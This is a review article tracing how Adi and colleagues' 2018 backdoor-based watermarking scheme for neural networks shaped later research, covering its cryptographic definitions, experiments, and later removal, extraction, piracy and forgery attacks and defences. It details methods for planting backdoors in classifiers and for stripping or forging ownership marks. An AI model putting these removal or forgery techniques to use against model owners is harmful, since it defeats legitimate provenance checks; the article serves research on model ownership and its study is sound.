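# The influence of Yossi Adi's 2018 watermarking paper on research into model ownership and provenance

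## What the 2018 paper defined, built and measured

A model watermark is a mark that the owner of a machine-learning model puts in it to recognise the model or a copy of it later. Most of these models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a large set of examples. This takes data, expertise and a lot of computing time, while copying the trained network takes almost none. A company that sells a trained network hands over a file, which the customer can give away, resell, or run behind an online service that answers queries without showing the weights. If the network is run behind such a service, the seller has to recognise it from its answers alone.

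In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to do this by training the network to give secret wrong answers to secret inputs, then checking whether a suspect network gives the same wrong answers. They presented the work that August at the USENIX Security Symposium. Yossi Adi, Carsten Baum, Benny Pinkas and Joseph Keshet were at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and Moustapha Cisse was at Facebook AI Research. The paper combines a machine-learning experiment with a set of cryptographic definitions, and the two fit together less closely than they first appear to.

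Adi and colleagues' 2018 paper had 687 citations in the Scopus database, according to a copy of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's research portal stored on 5 March 2026. That count is good evidence that researchers know the paper, but it doesn't distinguish between teams that reused the method, borrowed a definition, broke the scheme or mentioned it in a sentence of background.

### Marking the weights

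Software sellers can already use digital signatures, but these don't work for neural networks. *The Ubiquity of Machine Learning and its Challenges to Intellectual Property* (Baum, 2018), written for a general audience, explains that a signature becomes invalid when a single bit of the signed object changes, and anyone can retrain a network slightly, changing its weights, without making it less accurate. A seller could keep the network on its own servers and sell only access, but that doesn't suit a hospital that must keep its queries private or a car with no internet connection.

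Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, had already developed a mark that tolerates retraining, stored in the network's weights. They picked one layer, averaged its weights into a vector w, and fixed a secret random matrix X. Bit j of the mark is 1 if the sum Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. During training, they added a penalty to the loss function that pushed each sum towards the sign that gives the intended bit, so the network learned its task and the mark together. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, test error was 7.97% with a 256-bit mark and 8.04% without it. Every bit was still readable after fine-tuning (further training of a finished network), and also after the team deleted the smallest 65% of the weights in the marked layer. Writing a second mark over the first flipped 30.9%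 of the original bits in one layer, but only 0.4% in another.

Reading Uchida and colleagues' watermark requires access to the model's weights, which a thief who offers the model through a query service will not provide. Adi and colleagues also objected that Uchida and colleagues had not dealt with fraudulent ownership claims, and that an owner could use the secret key only once, because anyone who has seen it can remove the watermark.

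### Backdoors and commitments

The alternative came from backdoor attacks, which train a model to give chosen, usually wrong, outputs for chosen inputs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who outsources training and accepts the returned network if it scores well on a private test. A dishonest trainer can pass that test and still plant a backdoor by adding training pictures that have a false label and carry a small pattern (the trigger). Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs bore a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than 1%. After they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger appeared.

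This is alarming to a customer but looks close to ideal for a seller who wants to mark a model, because the behaviour is invisible in ordinary use, barely reduces accuracy and survives some retraining. The title of the 2018 paper, "Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength", refers to this use of a backdoor. The paper defines a backdoor as a pair (T, T_L), where T is the trigger set, a fixed list of secret inputs, and T_L assigns each of them a label that differs from the true one. This is narrower than the sticker, which works on any picture of a stop sign. In their experiments, Adi and colleagues used abstract images that show nothing the network has learned to name, so the images have no true label and any label counts as wrong.

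Zhang and colleagues also proposed a trigger-set scheme in 2018. In the slides for the conference talk, *Turning Your Weakness into a Strength*, Baum, Pinkas and colleagues describe it as the "same technique, different choice of trigger set". A later paper that marks models with trigger sets may therefore not have got the idea from Adi and colleagues, though the cryptographic treatment is more distinctively theirs.

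That treatment starts from an obvious fraud. Anyone can feed a stranger's network some nonsense images, write down the answers, and present the list as a trigger set. To block this, the owner has to prove that the list existed first, without revealing it. A cryptographic commitment makes this possible. To commit to a value x, the owner picks a random string r and publishes c = Com(x, r). Nobody can learn x from c, which cryptographers call the hiding property. Later the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can check them against c. The owner cannot feasibly find a different pair that also fits c, so x cannot be changed after c is published. This is the binding property.

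### KeyGen, Mark and Verify

The scheme has three algorithms.

- KeyGen draws n trigger inputs and their wrong labels. It commits separately to every input and every label, with fresh random strings, which makes 2n commitments. The triggers, labels and random strings form the secret marking key, mk. The commitments form the public verification key, vk.
- Mark takes a model and mk and plants the backdoor. It can continue the training of an existing model or train a new one from scratch on ordinary data and triggers together.
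- Verify takes mk, vk and a suspect model. It checks that each assigned label really is wrong, and that each trigger and label opens its commitment. Then it queries the model on all the triggers and accepts the claim if at most a fraction ε of the answers differ from the assigned ones.

Verify only needs to query the model, so it can test a suspect network behind an online service. The owner must publish the verification key vk before any dispute, and Adi and colleagues suggest using a time-stamped public record such as a blockchain. A suspect model counts as marked if it gives the assigned labels for at least a share 1 − ε of the triggers.

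The owner needs enough triggers that a false claimant is unlikely to succeed by luck, but not so many that the model loses accuracy. For a model with 10 classes and a tolerated error of 10%, 22 triggers are enough to keep a false claimant's chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. This assumes that the model's answers to the claimant's triggers are independent and random, so each matches with probability 0.1. The claimant needs 90% of them to match, which is 0.8 above the expected rate. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value, bounds the chance of success by exp(−2|T|(0.8)²), where |T| is the number of triggers. This bound falls below 2⁻⁴⁰ when |T| exceeds 40 · ln 2 / 1.28, or about 21.7.

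The general form of this bound is |T| > n · ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²), where |L| is the number of classes and 2⁻ⁿ the acceptable risk. The preprint by Adi and colleagues and the conference version both instead give |T| > n · ln(2) / (1/|L| + ε − 1). That denominator is −0.8 in the example and negative for any sensible threshold, so a trigger set of any size would satisfy the condition. This looks like an algebra error, and it does not undermine the scheme, because the team used 100 triggers, far more than the corrected bound requires.

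The assumption of independence is more questionable. In the paper's formal model, a network's answer to a meaningless input is uniformly random over the possible runs of training. This does not mean that its answers to two such inputs are independent of each other, or that a claimant who searches for inputs on which trained networks tend to agree is only guessing. Later challenges to the ownership proof target this assumption.

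### Four requirements and a theorem

Adi and colleagues took their terminology from cryptographic work on program obfuscation and on watermarking cryptographic functions. They required a watermarking scheme to have four properties.

It must be *functionality-preserving*: the marked model is about as accurate as the unmarked one on inputs that have a true label.

*Unremovability* means that an attacker who has the marked model and vk, and knows exactly how the scheme works, cannot produce a model of similar accuracy that Verify rejects. Read literally, the definition is too strong for any scheme to meet, because it covers every attacker who runs in polynomial time (the usual notion of feasible computation in cryptography), and such an attacker can train a fresh network from scratch. The proof therefore covers only attackers who spend much less time than training would take. Baum's informal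 version has the same limit, since it defines a secure mark as one that nobody can remove with little computation while keeping the model nearly as accurate.

*Unforgeability* requires that an attacker who knows the owner's public key vk but not the marking key mk cannot produce another marking key that passes Verify with vk. The slides give a stronger version, in which the attacker already has trigger examples and their labels.

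*Non-trivial ownership* means that nobody can create a key pair in advance and use it to claim a model they have never seen. The attacker must fix the key pair before the owner trains and marks the model, and wins if Verify accepts the pair.

Theorem 1 states that KeyGen, Mark and Verify meet all four requirements under three assumptions. The first is that the set of inputs with true labels is larger than any polynomial in n, so that n deliberate errors are a negligible fraction of it. The second is that a secure commitment scheme exists, which is uncontroversial. The third, that a "strong" backdoor exists, is the difficult one to satisfy.

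A strong backdoor has two properties: two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never overlap, and the backdoor is *persistent*. Persistency means, roughly, that if a procedure can remove the backdoor from a marked model in time t and keep the model accurate, the same procedure can make any model, however bad, accurate in time t. Removing the backdoor would then take at least as long as training a model from scratch.

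With that granted, the proof of unremovability relies on commitments hiding their contents. The attacker's only extra help is vk, which consists of commitments. Adi and colleagues replace these one at a time with commitments to unrelated triggers. Because the contents are hidden, the attacker does essentially as well with the useless key as with the real one. An attacker who could remove the watermark with vk could therefore also remove it without help, which would contradict persistency. The argument for non-trivial ownership relies on binding, which prevents anyone from changing a commitment's contents later. A false claimant therefore has to fix inputs and wrong labels beforehand. An accurate model will give true labels for the meaningful inputs and random labels for the meaningless ones, so in both cases too few of its labels will match the claimant's.

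The theorem shows that the watermark is hard to remove, assuming the underlying backdoor is hard to remove. Most security proofs in cryptography also reduce one problem to another, but the underlying problem is usually one that people have attacked for decades. In 2018, the persistency of neural backdoors had been tested far less. Experiments can support the assumption but cannot prove it, because they only cover the attacks that someone tried, and later attackers did remove watermarks of this kind.

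The reduction also does not cover partial damage to the watermark. Persistency concerns an attacker who restores correct answers on nearly the whole trigger set, but an attacker can defeat Verify by changing slightly more than a fraction ε of the assigned answers, whether or not the new answers are correct. With a 10% tolerance, changing 11 answers out of 100 is enough. The proof treats any attack that defeats Verify as if it had restored nearly all the correct answers.

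### Proving ownership in private and in public

Running Verify reveals the marking key, mk, and anyone who sees it can retrain the model on the triggers and destroy the watermark. Theorem 1 therefore establishes only *private* verification, in which the owner convinces an honest third party who keeps the key secret. Adi and colleagues considered this sufficient for intellectual-property disputes, where a judge can serve as the third party. *Public* verification would let the owner prove ownership repeatedly, to anyone, with the same verification key, vk.

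A simple approach is to plant several backdoors and use up one in each proof, but too many backdoors reduce the model's accuracy. To allow unlimited proofs, the team sketched a protocol based on zero-knowledge arguments, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Checking that the assigned labels are wrong is difficult because it takes human judgement, and a human would have to see the triggers. The protocol therefore reveals some of them. The owner commits to 4n triggers, and a hash of the commitments selects about half of them for opening, so the owner cannot choose which. If the opened triggers all have wrong labels, then with overwhelming probability at least half of the unopened ones do too. The owner embeds only the unopened triggers in the model, then proves in zero knowledge that they match their commitments and that the model gives nearly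 all of them their assigned labels.

Revealing half the trigger set is safe only because the triggers are unrelated random images, so seeing some gives no clue to the rest. The team did not implement the protocol and listed a practically efficient zero-knowledge proof as an open problem.

### The experiments

For the tests, Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract images and gave each a random label. One image of swirling shapes, for example, was labelled "automobile". They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. They mixed two of these trigger images into each training batch, as using more than two worked less well. They watermarked some models while training them from scratch and others only after ordinary training had finished.

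| Model | Test accuracy | Trigger accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, unmarked | 93.42% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, marked from scratch | 93.81% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, marked after training | 93.65% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, unmarked | 74.01% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, marked from scratch | 73.67% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, marked after training | 73.62% | 100% |
| ImageNet, unmarked | 66.64% | 0% |
| ImageNet, marked from scratch | 66.51% | 100% |

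The marked models give the assigned label for every trigger image and lose almost no test accuracy. The marked CIFAR-10 models are more accurate than the unmarked one, presumably because of noise, but the paper reports only single figures, with no spread over repeated runs. Unmarked models give the assigned trigger labels about as often as chance predicts. This is reassuring about accidental matches, but it does not test whether someone could falsely claim a model by choosing triggers carefully.

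To test whether the watermark could be removed, Adi and colleagues gave the attacker as much training data and as many passes over it as the original training had used. The attacker could update the last layer or all layers, starting from either the existing last layer or a randomly reset one. Models watermarked from scratch kept roughly their full trigger accuracy under all four treatments. Watermarks added after training were more fragile, and on CIFAR-100 their trigger accuracy collapsed when the attacker reset the last layer and retrained everything. Fine-tuning used the final, smallest learning rate of the original training, so each step changed the weights only slightly. A real attacker would have no reason to keep the rate that low. Adi and colleagues released their code and trigger images, which let others try harsher settings, at least on CIFAR-10.

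Moving a model to a new task weakened the watermark more. After 20 passes over STL-10, another ten-class image collection, a marked CIFAR-10 model still gave 72% of the assigned answers, and a CIFAR-100 model gave 62%. An ImageNet model transferred to CIFAR-10 gave 24%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would match about 0.1% of the time, so even 24% is strong evidence of a common origin. But all three results are well below a 90% decision threshold, and Verify as defined would reject all three models unless the owner had chosen a much more lenient ε. Adi and colleagues did not specify a value for ε. They left for future work the question of how much someone can change a model before the original owner loses the claim to it.

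A network retrained for a new task has a new output layer with new classes, so it can no longer give the assigned labels. To get these transfer figures, the team saved the original output layer and put it back on the retrained network before testing. An owner who can only query a suspect model through an online service could not do this.

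## Whether the mark survives removal and copying

The 2018 paper's proof that the watermark can't be removed assumes that the attacker has limited computing time. Later researchers dropped that limit and allowed any method that leaves the attacker with a useful model. The watermark usually doesn't survive these attacks.

### Copying the answers

Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, restated the 2018 unremovability game in its original notation and tried to win it. They left out the commitments, which make no difference to the attack. Their main method was model extraction, in which the attacker sends ordinary inputs to the marked model, records the answers and trains a new network on them. This takes 20,000 to 30,000 queries and doesn't require the weights, the triggers or any correctly labelled data.

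The team tried this on models marked with 100 abstract images, as in the 2018 paper. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the copy gave the assigned label for 8.6% of the triggers, slightly less than the 10% expected from guessing, and lost 0.3 percentage points of test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the copy still gave the assigned label for 20% of the triggers. Across the three types of trigger tested on CIFAR-10, copies lost at most 3.7 points of accuracy.

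The CIFAR-10 copy took 158 minutes to make, while the marked model had taken 112 minutes to train. The 2018 theorem doesn't cover attacks that take longer than training, so this result doesn't refute it. But Shafieinejad and colleagues point out that Adi and colleagues had also expected persistency to hold against an attacker with unlimited computing power and little access to correct labels, and extraction is a good counterexample to that expectation.

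A thief who has the weights can remove the mark faster. The team's other removal attack shrinks the weights to disrupt the mark, then retrains the model on its own earlier answers. On CIFAR-10, this matched the extracted copy's accuracy in 33 minutes. Getting within 0.9 points of the marked model's accuracy took 190 minutes, so the time needed depends on how much accuracy the thief will give up.

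These attacks may not work reliably. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried a variety of settings and had difficulty removing a similar mark completely. They couldn't tell why, because the 2019 code was not public.

### Why a copy misses the odd images

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, explained the effect with a toy model. It takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if they add up to more than 1. The owner also makes it output 1 whenever the second number is −1, which never happens in normal use. A thief who sends only normal inputs learns nothing about −1. In their example the copy computes

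σ(0.96·R(x₁) + 1.08·R(x₂) − 1),

where R replaces negative numbers with zero, σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, and a result below one half counts as 0. When x₂ is −1, the highest value the copy can reach is σ(−0.04), just under one half. It outputs 0, and the mark is gone.

Abstract images have the same problem. They are so unlike anything customers would send that the mark barely affects them, but this also keeps the mark out of a stolen copy. A thief who copies a classifier by sending it photographs of cars and birds never sees it label a picture of swirls "automobile", so the copy doesn't learn that response.

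### Eleven schemes in one test

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test in *SoK*, using a large collection of removal attacks against eleven watermarking schemes on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They included the 2018 scheme, which they call "Adi", but tested it without the commitments.

Deciding whether a mark is gone requires a threshold, and Lukas and colleagues found no method for setting one in the papers they surveyed. For each scheme, they generated 100 random keys of 100 bits each and tested them on 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They then set the threshold at a level that an unmarked model would exceed about 5% of the time. For Adi's scheme, the threshold was 0.1504 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0066 on ImageNet.

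The CIFAR-10 figure is close to what a simple calculation gives. A model guessing at random among ten classes would match 10 of 100 triggers on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and would match about 15 or more only 5% of the time. On ImageNet, a single match out of 100 is enough to pass.

These thresholds are very generous to the owner. They suit a removal test, since a mark that falls below them really has gone, but a 5% risk of error is far too high for an accusation of theft. If matches are independent, 40 out of 100 on a ten-class model would put the risk below the 2⁻⁴⁰ that Adi and colleagues aimed for. The extracted CIFAR-10 copy from 2019 matched 20%, which falls between these levels. An unmarked model would do as well about once in 500 tries, so the result suggests copying but doesn't prove it.

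Lukas and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it brought the mark below the threshold and lowered test accuracy by no more than five percentage points. They also let both the owner and the attacker tune their methods, with the owner choosing the settings that held up best against the attacker's best response. Without this tuning, one could blame any failure on a badly configured watermark.

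No scheme survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could remove each mark while losing less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the entangled watermarks of Jia and colleagues. No single attack defeated all eleven schemes on ImageNet, but a combination of two did so on both datasets. The results for Adi's scheme are below.

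| Attack on Adi | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blurring images, or compressing and rebuilding them, before classification | Mark lost | Mark kept |
| Shrinking the weights, then fine-tuning | Mark lost | Mark lost |
| Training a new network on the model's answers | Mark lost | Mark lost |
| Training a network already trained on another task on the model's answers | Mark lost | Mark lost |
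| Copying the model with images from another domain | Mark kept | No accurate copy |

The blurring result damages the 2018 claim most. Blurring involves no retraining, and Lukas and colleagues report that a thief can use it to remove the Adi watermark on CIFAR-10 with negligible computation. The backdoor may still be in the weights, but an owner who queries the thief's service can't trigger it. Unlike training a copy from scratch, blurring is well within the 2018 paper's time limit, so the persistency assumption fails, at least on CIFAR-10.

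Lukas and colleagues also argue that the time limit was a mistake. Training their ImageNet model from scratch took about 100 hours on one rented graphics processor and cost $43. Starting from a network already trained on something else (transfer learning) cut this to 23 hours and about $10. They conclude that a motivated thief has enough computing power. This is convincing for image classifiers of that size, but less so for a model like GPT-3, for which Bansal and colleagues cite a training cost of around $4.6 million, excluding data and salaries.

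Even when computing is cheap, someone might steal a classifier to avoid labelling data. Lukas and colleagues assume the thief has plenty of images but few correct labels, and uses the stolen model to supply the missing ones. A successful copy took about 20,000 unlabelled images on CIFAR-10, or 5,000 with transfer learning, and at least 500,000 on ImageNet. Images from an unrelated domain didn't work. The meaning of unremovability had therefore changed by 2021, when an attack counted if it spared the thief the work of labelling, however much computing it took.

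### Tying the mark to normal data

Two of the eleven schemes had been designed to survive extraction. Jia and colleagues tried to make it impossible to copy the model's normal behaviour without copying the mark. They take images from one class, add a small pattern, and assign them the label of another class. During training they use the loss function

L = L_CE − κ · Σ SNNL,

where L_CE is the ordinary classification loss. SNNL, the soft nearest neighbour loss, grows as the network's internal representations of the marked images and of genuine images from the assigned class overlap, and the sum runs over the layers. The factor κ sets how much this overlap counts relative to accuracy. If the network uses the same features to recognise a real 7 and a marked 1, then a thief who copies its handling of 7s should pick up part of the mark too.

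Their baseline, which they attribute to Adi and colleagues, uses only the ordinary loss. It applies the 2018 training method to patterned triggers instead of the abstract images. The table shows how often the original model and the extracted copy gave the assigned label, after subtracting the rate for unmarked models.

| Data | Baseline: original | Baseline: copy | Entangled: original | Entangled: copy |
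| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 99.98% | 0.31% | 99.90% | 65.68% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.76% | 8.96% | 87.83% | 58.10% |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 98.67% | 3.55% | 96.49% | 41.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.90% | 7.83% | 25.74% | 18.74% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.37% | 8.31% | 67.87% | 21.55% |

Across these tests and a sixth with a deeper network, the copies kept 38.39% of the entangled mark on average, compared with 5.77% for the baseline. Entanglement lowered accuracy by an average of 0.81 points. The first three rows are strong evidence against Adi's method. The CIFAR rows are weaker evidence because the baseline had barely marked the original models, whereas Adi and colleagues reached 100% on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, the baseline's original mark was so weak that copying could reduce it very little.

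Jia and colleagues calculate that an owner could identify the copies with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries. In the tests by Lukas and colleagues, the entangled mark survived on both datasets when the thief trained a new network of the same design from scratch, but it failed when the thief used transfer learning. Their explanation is that the mark sits in low-level features, such as edge detectors, which transfer learning takes from another model instead of relearning them from the stolen one.

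### Putting the mark in the answers

Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019), in *DAWN*, instead assume that someone will copy the model and use the copying itself to plant the mark. Their system sits in front of a prediction API, the interface through which customers query a model, and gives wrong answers to a small share of the queries. A thief who trains a copy on the answers also trains it on the errors. Those queries become the trigger set, so the copy can carry the mark without being trained on strange images.

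The owner uses a secret key and a hash function to choose which queries get a wrong answer and what that answer is. The same query always gets the same answer, whoever sends it, so a thief can't find the errors by repeating queries or comparing accounts. The owner keeps a separate list of the errors each customer received, and can use it to tell which customer made the copy.

This scheme draws more on the 2018 definitions than the entangled watermarks do. Szyller and colleagues credit Adi and colleagues with three of their requirements: unremovability, non-trivial ownership and protection against ownership piracy. They add one, that the owner can link a copy to a customer. They also publish time-stamped commitments to the model and the lists of errors, and a trusted judge does the checking.

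To calculate how many errors this takes, Szyller and colleagues assumed a million customers, a judge who accepts that a model is a copy if it repeats more than half of the errors, and a risk of a chance match below 2⁻⁶⁴ over all the lists together. A ten-class model then needs 109 errors per thief, and a 256-class model needs 27. Given how many queries an extraction takes, this means falsifying between 0.03% and 0.43% of the answers. The calculation also assumes that an unrelated model repeats the errors only by chance. In tests with two published extraction attacks, the copies repeated between 71% and 100% of the errors, well above the judge's threshold.

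The scheme gives honest customers wrong answers at the same rate as thieves. This hardly matters for a photo-sorting service, but a hospital may not want a classifier that gives deliberately wrong answers even once in a thousand cases. Bansal and colleagues note that the scheme also doesn't help if someone steals the weights directly.

Szyller and colleagues acknowledge that a thief with unlimited natural data can remove the mark and keep the accuracy, either by fine-tuning the copy or by making a copy of the copy. They consider this unrealistic because thieves are usually short of data. Lukas and colleagues gave their thief a lot of data and also designed an attack for this scheme, in which the thief queries the model with several cropped or flipped versions of each image and averages the outputs. The attack removed the mark on both datasets. Szyller and colleagues had foreseen something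 like this and built in a step that treats similar inputs alike, but tested it only on MNIST.

### A guarantee for small changes

Bansal and colleagues wanted a proof instead of more experiments. Their certified watermark guarantees that no attacker, whatever their computing power or data, can remove the mark without changing the weights by more than a certain amount. They measure this change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The guarantee replaces the claim that no efficient attacker can remove the mark.

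The proof requires a different way of reading the mark. The owner adds random noise to the weights many times, measures the trigger accuracy each time, and takes the median. If θ stands for the weights, δ for the attacker's change, σ for the size of the noise and h_p for the trigger accuracy at percentile p, then

h₅₀%(θ + δ) ≥ h_Φ(−ε/σ)(θ) whenever δ is smaller than ε.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε and σ are both 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16, so the owner finds the 16th percentile of the noisy trigger accuracies before releasing the model. The median cannot fall below that figure if the attacker moves the weights by a distance of no more than 1. To raise the figure, Bansal and colleagues add noise to the weights while training the model on the triggers.

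The triggers most like the 2018 images come from an unrelated dataset. With these triggers, a CIFAR-10 model has a guaranteed trigger accuracy of 97% at a distance of 0.8, 35% at 1 and zero at 1.2. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%.

Real attacks move the weights outside this region almost immediately. A single pass of fine-tuning moved the CIFAR-10 model's weights by 2.85 at a low learning rate and by about 20 at a rate ten times higher. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker escapes the guarantee within 0.03 to 0.3 of a pass over the training data. They argue that a larger guarantee would be pointless, because an attacker who searches for the most harmful change of size 1.8 can reduce the model's accuracy to 8.4%. But a thief wants a model that still works, and fine-tuning can change the weights by much more than 1.8 while keeping the model useful.

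The owner also needs the suspect model's weights to add the noise, so the method loses the main practical advantage of the 2018 scheme. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the mark was still at 100% when read from the weights, but only 9% to 11% when read through queries alone, no better than guessing. Adding a penalty on large weights to one of the copying attacks reduced even the weight-based reading to zero. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a copy trained from scratch, because its weights have no connection to the original's.

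### A mark outside the network

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, name the 2018 scheme as one of the first two watermarks based on backdoors, and list entangled and certified watermarks among the attempts to make such marks more robust. Their own proposal attaches a separate component that checks digital signatures, rather than training the mark into the network. It builds on work that Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues published in 2022. When a query carries a valid signature from the owner, the component replaces the network's answer with the assigned wrong label. Otherwise it leaves the answer unchanged.

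In tests with 100 MNIST digits as triggers, models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet gave the assigned label for every trigger when the signatures were valid. Without valid signatures, the rate fell to 14% for CIFAR-10 and 0% for ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same because the weights were unchanged.

Two of the security claims follow from standard assumptions about signatures. Nobody without the secret key can produce a new valid signature, and someone who can only send queries can't tell that the component is there. The claim that the mark is persistent has weaker support. Ngo and colleagues prove that it survives any change to the classifier, but the proof assumes that the signature checker stays in place. Their thief obtains the model through malware or an insider, and someone with the whole file could delete the checker. They do list the need for black-box access, where outsiders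 can only send queries, as a limitation. They also acknowledge that the watermark doesn't protect against extraction, and suggest limiting queries or requiring users to authenticate.

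## Whether the mark proves ownership

Even if a mark survives every attack, the owner still has to convince a judge that they put it there. In ownership piracy, a thief trains a second mark into a model that already carries the owner's. In an ambiguity attack, a claimant leaves the model unchanged and searches for inputs that already produce the outputs they want. An accuser can also make a false claim by preparing a key that will match models other people train later. A dated record of the owner's key settles disputes over piracy and ambiguity attacks, but not over false claims.

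### A second mark in a marked model

Adi and colleagues wanted the owner's mark, at minimum, to survive when someone else adds a second one. Ideally, a judge could also tell the new mark from the original or easily remove the new one. They left this kind of piracy out of their theorem because an easily removed mark contradicts unremovability, and tested it experimentally instead. They added a second mark, made from 100 new abstract images, to models already marked from scratch, training it for as many passes as the original mark had taken. Then they fine-tuned the models. The original mark survived and its trigger accuracy rose, while the new mark's accuracy dropped sharply. A judge could therefore test a disputed model by fine-tuning it and checking whose mark remains.

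Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment and got the opposite result. They trained both marks for the same number of passes, then fine-tuned for ten more. On average over MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (a collection of German traffic signs), the pirate mark kept 82% accuracy and the original fell to 57%. The networks may explain the difference. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used a smaller one with 84.7% test accuracy, while the 2018 team's ResNet-18 reached 93.8%. If so, the test would be of little use to a judge, because its result would depend on the type of network.

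A pirate can add a second mark to a model with little data and training. Li and colleagues used 5,000 of the original training images and ten training passes to add one to a CIFAR-10 model, and it worked on 98% of its triggers. The model lost 0.7 percentage points of test accuracy, and the original mark still worked on 98.2% of its own triggers. On MNIST, the same attack reduced the original mark's success rate to 48.8%.

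Their remedy, null embedding, makes the model's ordinary accuracy depend on the mark. The owner chooses a small pattern of black and white pixels, 6 by 6 in most of the tests, and stamps it on training images. White pixels take the value 2,000 and black ones −2,000, in images whose values normally run from 0 to 1. The network has to learn to classify the stamped images correctly anyway:

F(x ⊕ [p, λ]) = F(x) = y,

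where x is an image, y its true label, p the pattern and λ the extreme value. A network trained this way from the start builds its ordinary classification rules around that pattern, and training in a different pattern later disrupts them.

Null embedding alone produced some false positives, probably because networks naturally ignore parts of an image. The owner therefore adds a backdoor in which the same pattern, with black and white swapped, always produces one fixed label. Hashes of the owner's digital signature determine the pattern, its position and the label. An authority checks the signature, rebuilds the pattern and stamps it on its own test images.

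On six tasks, ten passes of training to add a pirate's mark (one pass for a face-recognition model) cut the model's ordinary accuracy to between 11% and 36%, and accuracy on the pirate's mark reached only 5% to 28%. The attack also removed the owner's mark, so the only protection is that the pirate ends up with a useless model. On MNIST, replacing the mark took about ten times as much training as building a new model.

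The drawback of null embedding is that the owner must choose the mark before training begins. It can't protect a model that already exists, and changing the mark means retraining from scratch. It also lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.6% to 85.6%. Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to try it on ImageNet.

### Keys that fit an existing model

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, described a fraud that leaves the model's weights unchanged. They marked a CIFAR-10 model with the 2018 method, then forged a second set of triggers for it. They gave random labels to some ordinary images, added faint noise to each image, and adjusted the noise until the model gave those labels. This took about 100 seconds, 5% of the original training time, and used none of the training data. The model gave the assigned label for every forged trigger,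 just as it did for the real ones.

Fine-tuning doesn't expose the forgery either. After the team retrained the model on CIFAR-100, 25.0% of the real triggers and 27.8% of the forged ones still worked. After retraining on Caltech-101, another image dataset, the figures were 43.6% and 46.8%.

Fan and colleagues argue that such forgeries are always possible when a model's accuracy doesn't depend on the key someone presents. The forger can then search for a key without changing the weights, so the model stays just as accurate. They describe this search in their proof but assume that it succeeds, and their experiments support that assumption.

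To create the missing dependence, they add "passport" layers to the network. An ordinary network learns a scale γ and a shift β for the output X of a layer. A passport layer computes them from the layer's weights W and a secret passport P:

output = γX + β, with γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β),

where ∗ is convolution, the sliding weighted sum that image networks use. With the wrong passport, γ and β come out wrong and the network fails. The signs of the scales can also spell out a text, such as the owner's name, at one bit per channel.

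With the right passport, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was 94.6% accurate. Random passports reduced its accuracy to about 10%, and forgers who had the training data restored it to 70% at most. On AlexNet, an older and simpler design, forgers reached 84%, compared with 90.9% for the real passport. That gap is small enough that the verdict depends on how much lost accuracy a judge tolerates. Fan and colleagues set the limit at 3 points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18.

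Shipping the passport with the model slows each answer by about 10%, and the owner has to trust customers to guard the passport. Keeping it private more than doubles the training time, and the judge then needs the suspect model's weights. Fan and colleagues suggest adding a trigger set so the owner can check a remote service before asking for the weights.

Yiming Chen and colleagues soon defeated passports by making substitutes that keep a model accurate, according to *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). *CHIP* (2025) describes a newer version of passports built on a hash function. An authority still has to put the claimant's layers into the suspect model, then run four tests, one of which checks the model's accuracy.

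### What a timestamp settles

Fan and colleagues' definition of ownership verification contains no commitments or dates. Liu and colleagues point out that adding them defeats both the forger and the pirate. Both need the model before they can make their key, so an owner who registered a key before releasing the model will have the earlier date. But Li and colleagues note, about DAWN, that a pirate who registers before the true owner wins.

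Liu and colleagues say that most schemes other than DAWN don't explicitly mention timestamped commitments. The 2018 paper does propose a timestamped public record for the verification key.

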